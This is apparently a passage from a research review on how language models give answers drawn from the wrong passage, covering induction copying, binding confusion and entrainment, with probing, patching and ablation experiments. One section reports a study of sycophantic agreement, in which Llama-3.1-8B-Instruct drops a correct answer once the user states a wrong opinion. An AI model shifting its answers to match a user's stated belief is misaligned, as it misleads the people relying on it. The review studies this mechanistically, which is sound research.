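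The researchers divided errors into two kinds by comparing the logits $z$ of about 50 candidate answers, the set $C$, with those of all other tokens. For a right answer $v^*$, they calculated

$$\text{GateGap} = \max_{v \in C} z(v) - \max_{x \notin C} z(x), \qquad \text{ValueGap} = z(v^*) - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq v^*} z(v)$$

If the gate gap is negative, the model fails to enter answer mode and outputs something outside the candidate set, such as punctuation. If the gate gap is positive but the value gap is negative, the model enters answer mode but chooses the wrong candidate. Only the second kind of error can produce an answer from the wrong passage.

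In prompts whose filler repeated KEY2's value 12 times, 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were wrong candidates when each key was followed by 256 tokens of filler, and 98% were when it was followed by 512. When the filler was one unrelated token repeated, the shares were 21% and 1%.

Karim and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen2.5-3B to find the right value when the model chose the wrong candidate. With 256 tokens of filler, a probe of the last layer succeeded 74% of the time and a probe of a middle layer 8%, compared with 2% for a random choice among the candidates. They conclude that the model encoded the right value but didn't use it.

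The 2% baseline makes this result look stronger than it is. The prompt assigned only two values, so a probe that detected both and picked one at random would be right half the time. It could do better without encoding which value belonged to which key, because the question is always about KEY1 and the filler repeats the other value, so the right answer is the value that appears less often. The team didn't report a control that varied the queried key. With 512 tokens of filler, the last-layer probe's accuracy fell to 39%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two values.

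With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the researchers restated the true binding every 128 tokens in the filler, which put a copy near the question. This remedy is useful if one knows which binding the question will need. But it doesn't reveal the cause of the errors, because restating the binding gives the model a fresh pair to look up, a nearby string to copy and more mentions of the right word. The researchers designed controls that restated the wrong value or inserted an irrelevant statement in the same format, but reported results only for the true binding.

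### Readable information and used information

Even a well-controlled probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects, but patching those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, patching did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, similarly studied a probe for whether statements are true, and found that the features that best matched the probe's direction weren't necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

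A probe can also succeed when the error is in the lookup. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) found that in very small transformers, a probe could read the right answer almost perfectly even though the output depended on the wrong item in up to 87% of the cases that could reveal this. If this happened with the institutes, a probe might read "Okafor" at the final "by" while the model followed Moreau's binding. The probe alone couldn't show whether the model had looked up the wrong binding or looked up the right one and then overridden it.

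Training gives a probe another advantage over the model. Suppose the lookup always adds 1.5 to the right founder's score, but the model also adds 2 to whichever founder came last. If Petrov came last, the model will answer "Petrov" to every question. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn to subtract the 2, which the model doesn't do, and so recover the right founder from the activations.

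A probe can also pick up patterns that the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe can exploit noise even when the activations don't contain the information. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains how simple linear probes can go wrong too. In a limited sample, a direction that the network doesn't use will correlate slightly with the answer by chance, and a probe can use it to predict well. Limiting the size of the probe's weights reduces this risk. Both binding studies did so, though they didn't choose the limit by testing which directions the model used.

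Ravulapalli and Chadha describe a case in which the probe is right on every error, but the answer can also be read from the model's output scores (logits). Suppose, in the institutes example, that the right founder is equally likely to be Moreau or Okafor. The model always gives Moreau a logit of 0, and gives Okafor −1 when Okafor is right and −2 otherwise, so it always answers "Moreau". A probe could identify Okafor in every error, but so could anyone who saw the logits and knew what −1 meant. This is still an output failure, but it is caused by a fixed preference for Moreau, not by a loss of information between the last layer and the logits.

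They then tested whether real errors involve such a loss. They trained one classifier on Pythia-1.4B's final activations and another on the logits of the candidate answers, and tested both on prompts with new wording. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the activation classifier found the right answer 14% of the time and the logit classifier 18%, while picking one of the six answers in the prompt at random would give 17%. There was no clear difference in how well the two classifiers predicted overall.

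*Legible Failures* found the right answer in 64% of the same model's errors by probing a middle layer. The lower figure could reflect the different layer, the new wording or the small training set of about 20 examples per answer. Still, how often a model appears to hold the right binding clearly depends a lot on how researchers train and test the probe.

### A boost for any word in the prompt

If a model does retrieve the right founder, something other than a wrong match could override it. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models give a higher score to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Entrainment needs neither repeated text nor a binding. For a token $t$, a question $q$ and some earlier text $c$, the boost is

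$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid c, q) - \text{logit}(t \mid q)$$

The researchers asked five models factual questions after a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word. The boost appeared in every case. Putting a random word before questions about capital cities raised that word's average logit in Llama-3.1-8B from 3.59 to 8.68. The right capital still averaged 17.29, so the boost alone was usually far too small to change the answer. The size of the boost also depended on meaning, with false statements, such as one placing Japan in Africa, boosting their last word more than true ones did.

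Entrainment changes Okafor's lead over Moreau by $\Delta_{\text{Okafor}} - \Delta_{\text{Moreau}}$, so an equal boost to every founder has no effect on that lead. Entrainment could cause a wrong-passage answer if Moreau got a larger boost, for example because the prompt mentioned Moreau more often, and the difference exceeded the lead that the binding gave Okafor.

The repeated "banana" in the experiments by Karim and colleagues might have had this effect, but a comparison in their appendix suggests that repetition alone wasn't enough. In another version of the task, the filler repeated a wrong word without assigning it to a second key. With 256 tokens of filler, the right value still scored highest among the candidates in 91% of trials, compared with 16% when the wrong word was also assigned to KEY2. The second assignment seems to have mattered, and it could have done so by confusing the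 bindings. But it also gave an induction head a pattern to match, because "= [" came before "banana" and again at the end of the prompt.

The effect of model size depends on what kind of text causes the boost. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters in *Better and Worse with Scale*. Across that range, the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97, while the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30.

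### Which heads produce the boost

Niu and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for attention heads that they could switch off to reduce entrainment. They ran a separate search for each of 15 relations, such as a country's capital or a company's headquarters, and each search found between 30 and 110 of the model's 1,024 heads. For capitals, switching off 36 heads moved the average rank of the distracting word from about 38th to 1,290th. Because the sets differed, they concluded that the heads were specific to each relation.

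Their checks weaken that conclusion. When they repeated the search for capitals five times, any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either had found, so different sets can turn up even for the same relation. Switching off the heads for capitals also reduced entrainment for the other relations, though usually by less than switching off those relations' own heads.

Two later studies found that the heads are partly shared. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a model was to produce a whole sentence after seeing it in the prompt. In six models, 2% to 4% of all heads turned up in searches for at least 8 of 16 relations. Switching off these shared heads reduced the average boost from 2.02 to 1.11. Switching off each relation's own set reduced it to about zero, but when there was no distracting text,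 it lowered accuracy more than switching off the shared heads did.

In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) ran one search across 19 types of relation in Llama-3.1-8B and selected 80 heads, 75 of which also appeared in at least one search for a single relation. They scored each set of heads by how much of the right answer's lost lead it restored, with 1 meaning all of it. The shared set averaged 1.46 and the single-relation sets averaged 1.40, so both overcorrected. Heads found on one relation worked best on that relation, so the sharing isn't complete.

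These prompts resemble the institutes example more closely than a random word does. One reads "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", and the model has to avoid answering "Tokyo". But the shared template gives induction heads something to match, so some of the 80 heads could be induction heads. The model also knows "Beijing" from training, but would have to copy "Okafor" from the prompt, perhaps using the same heads.

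The same head can do both kinds of copying. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, removed the earlier text that an induction head would match, but left the word it might copy in its original place. The heads they tested still copied the word, but less strongly. If such a head promoted "Moreau", switching it off could correct the answer without showing whether the shared template had triggered the copying.

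Extra text can also weaken the right answer without strengthening a competing one. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Kukreja and colleagues found that the heads most closely associated with such losses attended less to the question when other text was present. Most of the lost support for the right answer came from the question's weaker contribution, and little came from the added sentence pushing the answer down. Blocking about ten of these heads from attending to the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. Distractor passages might similarly draw attention away from the words that identify the Farrow Institute, which would reduce Okafor's lead even if the binding were correct.

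## What behaviour can show when passages share a template

Most users of a language model can't read its activations, but they can change the prompt and count which wrong answers it gives. If induction copying and binding confusion respond differently to the same change, those counts are evidence about the cause of the errors.

### Five changes to the institute prompt

Suppose a model sometimes writes "Moreau" when completing "The Farrow Institute was founded by". The table shows what to expect under each of four possible causes when a researcher changes one thing in the prompt. Induction copying here means copying based on a match in literal wording. The two kinds of binding confusion are positional, in which the model has an imprecise signal of the passage's place, and lexical, in which it has an imprecise signal of the institute's name. "Derived" means that the prediction follows from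 how the mechanism works, and "measured" means that an experiment found something close to it.

| Change | Induction copying | Positional confusion | Lexical confusion | Entrainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the Dell passage but keep its facts | Fewer "Moreau" errors (derived) | No change (derived) | No change (derived) | No change (derived) |
| Reorder the passages | Errors stay with the passage whose wording matches best (derived) | Errors move to Farrow's new neighbours (measured by patching; mixed results for ordinary errors) | Errors stay with the most similar name (derived) | Errors stay with the name that gets the largest boost (derived) |
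| Rename the Dell Institute "Farlow" | More "Moreau" errors if the match is approximate (derived) | No change (derived) | More "Moreau" errors (measured, with conflicting results) | No change (derived) |
| Put each founder before the institute | No founder to copy, or the founder in the next passage (derived) | Errors still come from both neighbours (derived) | The model relies less on names and more on direct pointers (measured by patching) | No change (derived) |
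| Mention Moreau again in an unrelated sentence | No change if the words before the name are new (derived) | No change (derived) | No change (derived) | More "Moreau" errors (boost from a first mention measured, from a second derived) |

Most of the table is derived, so it mainly lists experiments to run. The fourth row lists an unusual prediction for copying. If the passages read "Okafor founded the Farrow Institute. Petrov founded the Hale Institute.", the first name after "Farrow Institute" is Petrov. A head that matched on the institute and copied the next name would therefore answer with the founder from the following passage, never the preceding one, whereas a blurred positional signal could produce either error. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed by patching that models switch routes when the answer comes first, but they didn't count which wrong answers models give without patching.

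Ghaffari and colleagues came closest to comparing the first row with the third. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.9% with same-format records when the names were unrelated, and 100% when the names were close variants of the target's. Name overlap, measured by three-character sequences, was 0.010 in the first condition and 0.317 in the second. GPT-4.1 also scored higher with the similar names, but the difference was much smaller (96.7% and 98.3%).

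For Claude, a shared format did more harm than similar names, which fits copying better than lexical confusion. This result doesn't rule out positional confusion, because many records in one format may also give the model more comparable items to keep apart. The result for names conflicts with that of Enouen and Galhotra, whose small models made many more errors when keys shared two of their four words.

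### Template and distance in one experiment

Rewording and reordering best separate copying from positional confusion, so it makes sense to vary both at once. Suppose the prompt has 20 institute passages, with the target, Farrow's, in the middle. The Dell passage either shares the target's template or is reworded, as in "The Dell Institute owes its existence to Moreau". It is either next to the target or six places away, and comes before it as often as after it. The other 18 passages keep the same wording throughout. The question always uses the target's wording, and only "Moreau" counts as an error. Across questions, the names should rotate and the two wordings should swap roles, so that the result doesn't depend on any single name or phrase.

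Now suppose each of the four combinations gets 1,000 questions. With a distant distractor, the model makes errors on 4% of questions when the distractor is reworded and 6% when it shares the template. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.06 \times 0.94}{1000}} \approx 0.0097$$

or about one percentage point. The rise of two points is just over twice that, barely past the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. If the true rise were two points, an experiment of this size would miss it almost half the time. It would take about 1,900 questions per combination to detect it 80% of the time.

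An easier improvement is to ask the same 1,000 questions with both wordings. Suppose 30 questions fail with both, 10 fail only with the reworded distractor and 30 fail only with the shared template. The error rates are still 4% and 6%, but the standard error of the difference drops to about 0.6 points because the questions that fail with both wordings cancel out.

Copying alone predicts that the template matters equally at both distances and that distance itself doesn't matter. Positional confusion alone predicts the reverse. Real results could easily show both effects, as in these invented error rates:

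| Position of the distractor | Reworded | Shared template |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | 4% | 6% |
| Adjacent | 6% | 12% |

Here the template adds two points when the distractor is distant and six when it is adjacent, so the interaction is four points. With 1,000 separate questions in each combination, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.6 points.

Some interaction in percentage points should appear even if wording and position contribute separately, so its presence is not enough to conclude that a shared template causes errors by making neighbouring passages harder to tell apart. Because models exponentiate their scores, adding a fixed amount to Moreau's score multiplies the odds of a "Moreau" answer. In the table, sharing the template multiplies those odds by 1.53 for a distant distractor, and so does moving a reworded distractor next to the target. If these contributions are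 separate, both changes together should give 8.9%, rather than the 8% expected from adding percentage points. On the log-odds scale, the observed 12% is only about 1.2 standard errors above that prediction. It would take several times as many questions to be confident that the interaction is real.

If wording and position influence each other, a shared template might, for example, bring the markers of neighbouring passages closer together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched Gemma-2-2B and found that its lexical and positional signals can interact in this way. When the two signals pointed to nearby groups, the lexical signal had a stronger effect and the positional signal a weaker one. When the groups were far apart, neither signal affected the other. A similar name could therefore cause more errors when it appears in the next passage than when it appears in a distant one.

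Finding no interaction would be harder to interpret. It could mean that copying and positional confusion cause separate errors. But a single attention head that adds a score for wording to a score for position could produce the same pattern.

### When one key has many values

Many published counts of where wrong answers come from are for a related task, in which the prompt gives the same key several values in turn and asks for the latest. When earlier material makes later material harder to recall, psychologists call it proactive interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models on 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", each with between 3 and 400 values, and interleaved the updates to different keys. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the sequence. With the most updates,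 models increasingly gave one of the first few values or a value that had never appeared.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used a similar task with up to 300 values per key. They asked for either the latest value or the first one, and sorted the errors from 54 models:

| Kind of error | Asked for the latest value (9,753 errors) | Asked for the first value (5,409 errors) |
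|---|---|---|
| Another value of the same key | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| A value of a different key | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| No value | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| A value found nowhere in the prompt | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Close to the right value but inexact | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The tiny share of invented values conflicts with Wang and Sun's account of heavy interference. Part of the difference could come from the models each team chose or how it defined an invented value.

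*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same concentration on one key. In a simple version with one repeatedly updated variable, Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors. It gave an old value of the right variable in 331 of them and copied some other value from the prompt in the other two.

Only the "different key" errors in these results resemble wrong-passage answers. They were rare, but the tasks made them unusually easy to avoid. Wang and Sun drew each key's values from its own category, as did Chattaraj and Raj. A "different key" error would therefore mean, for example, answering with an art movement when asked for a landform, which a model could rule out from the meaning of the words without consulting any binding. In the institute passages, all the founders are people, so a model can't rule out a wrong founder this way.

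Such errors still happen occasionally. In one dialogue from Guo, Fang and colleagues, the user set a music genre to classical and, much later, a meal style to pescatarian. When asked for the current music genre, the model answered "pescatarian".

The same-key errors don't favour either explanation. If "visual art:" comes before every value, neither a literal match of any length nor a lookup by name can tell the values apart. Only the order of the updates identifies the latest one. In the institute passages, by contrast, "Farrow" occurs in only one passage and can distinguish it from the others.

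A control task from Guo, Fang and colleagues is closer to the institutes. The prompt assigned values to several independent variables, and the model had to report the latest value of each. It almost never gave one variable's value for another. But errors differ greatly between tasks. The same researchers also ran a variable-tracking test from RULER, an existing benchmark, in which the model has to follow chains of assignments, and 99.5% of the failed answers included something from the wrong chain.

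The results of these studies also differ on whether wrong answers come from near the target. When Qwen2.5-7B had two old values to choose from, all 54 of its old-value errors gave the more recent one. With eight old values, the most recent accounted for 44% of such errors, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. This pattern resembles a blurred positional signal. Chattaraj and Raj found the opposite with three values per key. The wrong answers had an average position of 0.12, on a scale from 0 for the first value to 1 for the last. Their prompts had 46 keys instead of one repeatedly updated variable, among other differences, so each finding may hold for its own task.

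### Repeating a wrong answer

The last row of the table covers what happens when a distractor's answer appears again. Guo, Fang and colleagues tested something similar in long dialogues about a user's preferences. In one comparison, the user mentioned an old preference again and made clear that it was out of date. Moving this reminder closer to the question, with the messages otherwise unchanged, raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that gave an old preference from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old preferences in either case.

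Entrainment might contribute to this effect, but the number of mentions was the same in both conditions, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. The reminder also named the variable, as in "visual was an earlier choice for my learning style". This put the old value back beside the words in the question, which could help an attention head match on wording or create a new binding, or both. For the institutes, a cleaner test would repeat "Moreau" in a sentence that mentions no institute and doesn't use the template, such as "Moreau kept bees". Repeating another founder's name in the same way could serve as a control.

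### Agents and people who share a name

AI agents can make a similar mistake when they act on records instead of answering questions. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing a colleague called Alex or rescheduling an event. With the four methods that required the agent to act, agents always chose the right tool but applied it to the wrong person, document or event in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs.

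These figures are weaker evidence of binding confusion than the title suggests, because most of the errors came from two kinds of task. In one, the right calendar event depended on timing, and agents chose wrongly in 90% to 100% of runs. In the other, the instructions didn't identify a single target, so any action counted as an error. The error rate was 20% when people or objects shared a name. It was zero for near-duplicate records with very similar titles or descriptions, for similar customer accounts, and for different versions of a document. Similar records alone were therefore not enough to confuse the agents in these small tests. Two other methods eliminated wrong-entity actions by letting the agent ask for clarification, but agents using them completed only 26.0% and 31.7% of tasks.

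Documents about people with the same name should be a harder test for retrieval by name. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) built such a test from Wikipedia. Each question came from two documents about different entities that had the same name and shared a phrase of four to nine words. The model then had to answer the ambiguous question for every entity in the documents it received. For example, Llama 2 7B merged two US senators called Grundy into one who served in both 1829 and 1929. Even GPT-4 gave a complete answer, pairing each entity with its own fact, for only about 38% of questions, or 58% after seeing two worked examples.

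These models date from 2023. Most of their incomplete answers weren't wrong-passage answers. A model that gives one senator's dates without saying which senator it means may still have bound the dates correctly. Giving each senator the other's dates would be a clearer sign of binding confusion, but the researchers found no such swap in the 600 outputs they read. If those outputs were independent, the true rate is probably below 0.5%. So even when names and some of the wording overlap, models may omit or merge entities far more often than they swap their attributes.

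### Questions that don't repeat the passage

NoLiMa (short for "no literal matching"), a 2025 benchmark, takes a different approach by removing the wording that the question shares with the target passage. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an example in which a long text contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden, because a head that only matches literal text has almost no shared wording to match.

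A newer version, in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), uses texts of 10,000 to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer. The citation helps in studying wrong-passage answers because it gives some evidence of which passage the model used. If the model answers "Moreau" and cites the Farrow passage, it may have found the right passage but produced the wrong name. If it cites the Dell passage, it more likely chose the wrong passage. However, the model could also pick a sentence to fit an answer it has already given.

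Failure on a test like this could mean that the model needs shared words to find the right passage. Testing whether shared words also lead it to a wrong passage requires a distractor that repeats the question's wording. In the institutes example, the question could ask who founded the Farrow Institute. The target passage would say that Okafor "set up" the institute, and only the Dell passage would use "founded". If the model answered "Moreau" more often than when neither passage used "founded", that would suggest that wording affects its choice.

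### What the answers leave open

The newest models may make too few errors on simple lists for these experiments to work. Guo, Fang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 what one of 16 slots contained after 2,048 operations had moved items among them. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt stated the final contents directly. When the prompt gave a log of the operations instead, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18. A model that gets only two questions in a thousand wrong would produce far too few errors for the template-and-distance experiment. Researchers would need longer lists or harder questions, which could introduce other causes of error.

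The answer format can also hide where errors come from. On one test where preferences change, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70% of the time whether it answered freely or chose from a list. Old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors in free answers but 29.4% in multiple choice. An experiment that offered four founders as options might therefore be misleading about which distractors compete with the correct answer.

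Even when there are many errors to study and the models answer freely, the same wrong name can come from a failure of storage, lookup or output. When models gave an old value in the dialogues from Guo, Fang and colleagues, probes still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the models used the information, but it couldn't have been detected from the wrong answers alone. Chattaraj and Raj interpret their behavioural results as evidence of two separate memory processes, but acknowledge that the results could come from two bottlenecks in a single process.

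Rewording, the most promising test in the table, is meant to change the surface match while leaving the bindings alone, but it may change both. Dai and colleagues found that a model's record of an attribute depends partly on the relation the sentence expresses, so a model might store "owes its existence to" differently from "was founded by". If errors fell after the rewording, the cause could be a weaker text match or better-separated bindings. A closer paraphrase, such as "was established by", would be less likely to change the bindings, but it would also leave more for an approximate induction head to match, so a null result would be hard to interpret. Swapping the stored markers while leaving every word in place avoids this problem but requires access to the model's activations.

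## Interventions that can separate copying from mixed-up bindings

Researchers with access to a model's activations can change one suspected cause of an error without changing the prompt. The most developed design of this kind is the pair of prompts that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to distinguish the three retrieval routes.

### One pair of prompts and four predictions

In the institutes example, the original prompt keeps the usual order and asks about the Hale Institute, so the correct answer is Petrov. The donor prompt rearranges the pairs and asks about the Corvin Institute, so its correct answer is Okafor.

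| Place | Original prompt | Donor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corvin, Lind | Dell, Lind |
| 2 | Dell, Moreau | Corvin, Okafor |
| 3 | Farrow, Okafor | Farrow, Moreau |
| 4 | Hale, Petrov | Hale, Petrov |
| Question | Hale | Corvin |

Researchers would run the donor prompt, save the residual stream at its final "by", and put it in place of the same vector in the original run. The answer then depends on what the vector contained:

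- If it held the place of the passage, the answer should be Moreau. Corvin comes second in the donor prompt, and Moreau is the second founder in the original.
- If it held the name "Corvin", the answer should be Lind, who founded the Corvin Institute in the original.
- If it held a direct pointer to "Okafor", the answer should be Okafor. A vector that already contained the copied word would give the same answer.
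- If it held nothing that the model uses to find the founder, the answer should stay Petrov.

The places have to vary from pair to pair. If position always led to the second passage, a general preference for the second founder would look like positional retrieval. The layer matters too, because patching at a late layer copies over the finished answer. For each model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the last layer before this happened.

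A further donor prompt helps separate a pointer from a copied word by naming Corvin's founder as Sato, who doesn't appear in the original prompt. Gemma-2-2B passed the same missing-word test with "cod". Patching in a pointer shouldn't produce "Sato", but patching one layer later should, which would show that the model can output names missing from its text. In another check, the team patched in a pointer and then blocked the final token from attending to the word the pointer referred to. The model stopped giving that word, so it still had to fetch the word from the text after the patch.

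### Why "Lind" doesn't settle the matter

"Moreau" would be hard to explain by literal copying, because nothing in the original's wording connects Corvin with Moreau. "Lind" could come from either literal copying or a lookup by name. The donor's final "by" may encode that the words "Corvin Institute was founded" came before it, and the same words come before "Lind" in the original. An induction head with a long enough match would therefore copy "Lind".

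The question in the patched run still mentions Hale, but in Gemma-2-2B that name is unlikely to restore "Petrov" because the team patched after layers 11 to 16, where the final token's attention to the entity in the question matters. Blocking that attention lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%.

Patching the founders instead of the final token also fails to distinguish retrieval by name from a long match. Suppose a donor prompt swaps "Dell" and "Farrow" but not the founders, so that Moreau is now the founder of the Farrow Institute. If researchers move the activations at "Moreau" and "Okafor" from this prompt into the original and ask about Farrow, retrieval by name predicts "Moreau". Swaps like this worked about as well in Gemma-2-2B as patching the final token. But a long match also predicts "Moreau", because that name follows the words "Farrow Institute was founded by" in the donor prompt.

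### Changing markers and wording separately

The marker swap that Feng and Steinhardt used avoids this problem for position, because averaging over many prompts removes any particular institute's name from the vector. After a swap between "Moreau" and "Okafor", a model that follows positional markers should answer a question about Farrow with "Moreau". A model that copies by matching words should still answer "Okafor", because the swap doesn't change the words or any record of them. A model that looks up the founder by the institute's name should also answer "Okafor", so an unchanged answer doesn't prove copying.

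Accurate answers don't guarantee that such a swap will work. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* reports a similar test on transformers trained from scratch to complete patterns such as A-B-A and A-B-B. When any token could play either role in training, swapping the averaged vectors for the two roles changed the answer 98% of the time. When each token always played the same role, the models could memorize each token's role. They still scored almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt, but the swap had almost no effect.

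Putting the founder first, as in "Okafor founded the Farrow Institute", also distinguishes long-match copying from binding, because literal copying then yields no founder or, with a looser match, the founder in the next passage.

The pair of prompts has to change for this order, because the next name after "Corvin Institute" in the original is now Moreau, which both loose copying and positional retrieval would predict. We can separate the two by adding a fifth passage to the end of the original prompt, in which Nilsson founds the Ingram Institute, and by putting Corvin third in the donor prompt, with Nilsson as its founder. Patching the final token should then produce "Okafor" if the model retrieves by position, "Nilsson" if it uses a direct pointer, and "Moreau" if it copies the next name. "Petrov" would again mean that the patch moved nothing relevant.

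Researchers can also patch a head's keys, which affect where it attends, separately from the values it copies. Suppose the model wrongly answers "Moreau" to the question about Farrow. Researchers can do a second run with the Dell passage reworded as "The Dell Institute owes its existence to Moreau", then move only the keys at "Moreau" from that run into the first. If a match on wording caused the error, Moreau should lose attention. If the markers caused it, the error should remain, provided the rewording hasn't changed the markers. Researchers can also shift the markers in the keys without changing the wording. Moreau should then lose attention if the markers caused the error, and the error should remain if the wording did.

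Patching the values tests whether the right heads were chosen. If the values come from a prompt in which Sato founded the Dell Institute, the answer should change from "Moreau" to "Sato" under both accounts, because both involve copying from the selected place. If the answer doesn't change, the wrong name reaches the output through other heads.

### Heads that act as pointers

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, changed queries and keys separately in a task where literal copying gives the wrong answer. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction then swaps the contents of R and S, and the model has to say what Box R contains. Literal copying would give "rabbit", the word that earlier followed "Box R contains the", but the right answer is "sock".

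Gemma-2-9B had an accuracy of 1.00 when the researchers compared only the logits of the objects in the prompt. They found 38 of its 672 attention heads that kept accuracy at 0.89 when they replaced every other head's output with its average. Keeping random sets of 38 heads instead gave an accuracy of 0.34.

One group of these heads seemed to act as pointers. The researchers replaced the group's attention weights with those from a prompt whose answer was in the first place instead of the second. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79. In a control, the other prompt had different objects, but its answer was in the same place as the original's. The logit of the other prompt's answer rose by only 0.26, so the patch changed where the model retrieved from without bringing in the other prompt's word.

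Moving attention weights shows that where a head attends matters, but it doesn't show what the head matched on. Oh and Demberg therefore estimated the average difference between two binding IDs in the heads' queries and in their keys, then used these differences to shift the queries and keys separately. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The middle column is the change in the log ratio of attention on the other binding to attention on the right one. The last column is how far the output logits moved towards the other object.

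| What the researchers shifted | Attention | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 |
| Keys at boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 |
| Keys at boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 |
| Keys at objects only | 2.25 | 4.35 |
| Query and keys together | −0.12 | 1.57 |

Shifting the query alone multiplied the attention ratio by about 14. Shifting the query and the keys together restored the match and removed the effect on attention. This is strong evidence that the heads compare binding IDs, since matching on literal words wouldn't explain why the shifts cancel. The output didn't recover completely, so the shifted vectors may also have affected something else in the model.

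In the institutes example, shifting the pointer heads' query from the third place to the second should make the model answer "Moreau". Swapping the markers in the founders' keys should have the same effect, and doing both should return the answer to "Okafor". If the heads instead match on words, none of these changes should affect the answer more than a random vector does.

The cancellation may not appear in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the query changed attention no more than shifting it in a random direction did. Shifting the keys had a clear effect, and the two shifts didn't cancel when combined. The averaged vectors may have missed whatever Llama's queries contain, so researchers should check that the method works when a model answers correctly before using it to study errors.

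### Which heads count as induction heads

Induction heads have two defining behaviours, prefix matching and copying, and a study that tests only one can easily mislabel a head. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They studied cases where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a multiple-choice question correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". The prompt ended with the same words up to the bracket, so an induction head could have produced the wrong answer by copying "B".

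The researchers had found a set of early heads that carried the user's opinion to the end of the prompt. To test whether these were induction heads, they scored prefix matching in the usual way, on 30 repeated sequences of 50 random tokens. They scored copying by how much a head raised the logit of the correct next token, compared with 512 random tokens that weren't in the sequence. They counted a head as an induction head if both scores were above the 95th percentile. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads qualified, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them.

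That count is weak evidence, because ten heads chosen at random would include none of the seven about 93% of the time. More convincingly, all ten had copying scores near zero. Eight of the ten strongest heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the opinion heads carried the answer itself or only a reference to it, by moving the heads' outputs into unrelated questions. Outputs from heads that retrieve answers made the original question's answer much more likely, but outputs from the opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect. Most of what the opinion heads carried was therefore useful only in the original prompt, as one would expect of a reference.

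A percentile cut-off always selects some heads, even in a model with no induction heads. For wrong-passage answers, both of a head's scores should therefore be clearly above zero as well as highly ranked. A head that passes should count as a cause of the errors only if its attention on the actual passages follows changes in their wording and removing the head affects the wrong answers. Concept induction heads need a separate test because random tokens give them no whole words to copy.

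### What ablation can and can't show

If a wrong match produced "Moreau", ablating the previous-token heads should remove the record of preceding words that the match relies on, and ablating the induction heads should remove the match itself. Either ablation should shrink Moreau's logit lead over Okafor, a change that accuracy alone wouldn't show. If the markers caused the error, the lead should stay about the same, even if both names' logits fall because the ablation removed some of the heads that copy names.

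The random heads used for comparison need to differ from the heads under study. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), the random heads came from outside the top 300 by induction score. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) matched their controls more closely in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They kept the 16 of 5,000 random three-head sets that were most similar to the set under study in depth and in how much removing them hurt task performance and changed the output.

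A high induction score doesn't mean that the model depends on the head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with or without short repeated strings mixed in. The strings made induction heads more active but didn't consistently help the models learn tasks from examples in the prompt. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer did more harm than removing random ones, but the relative drop in performance was largest in the models trained without the extra strings.

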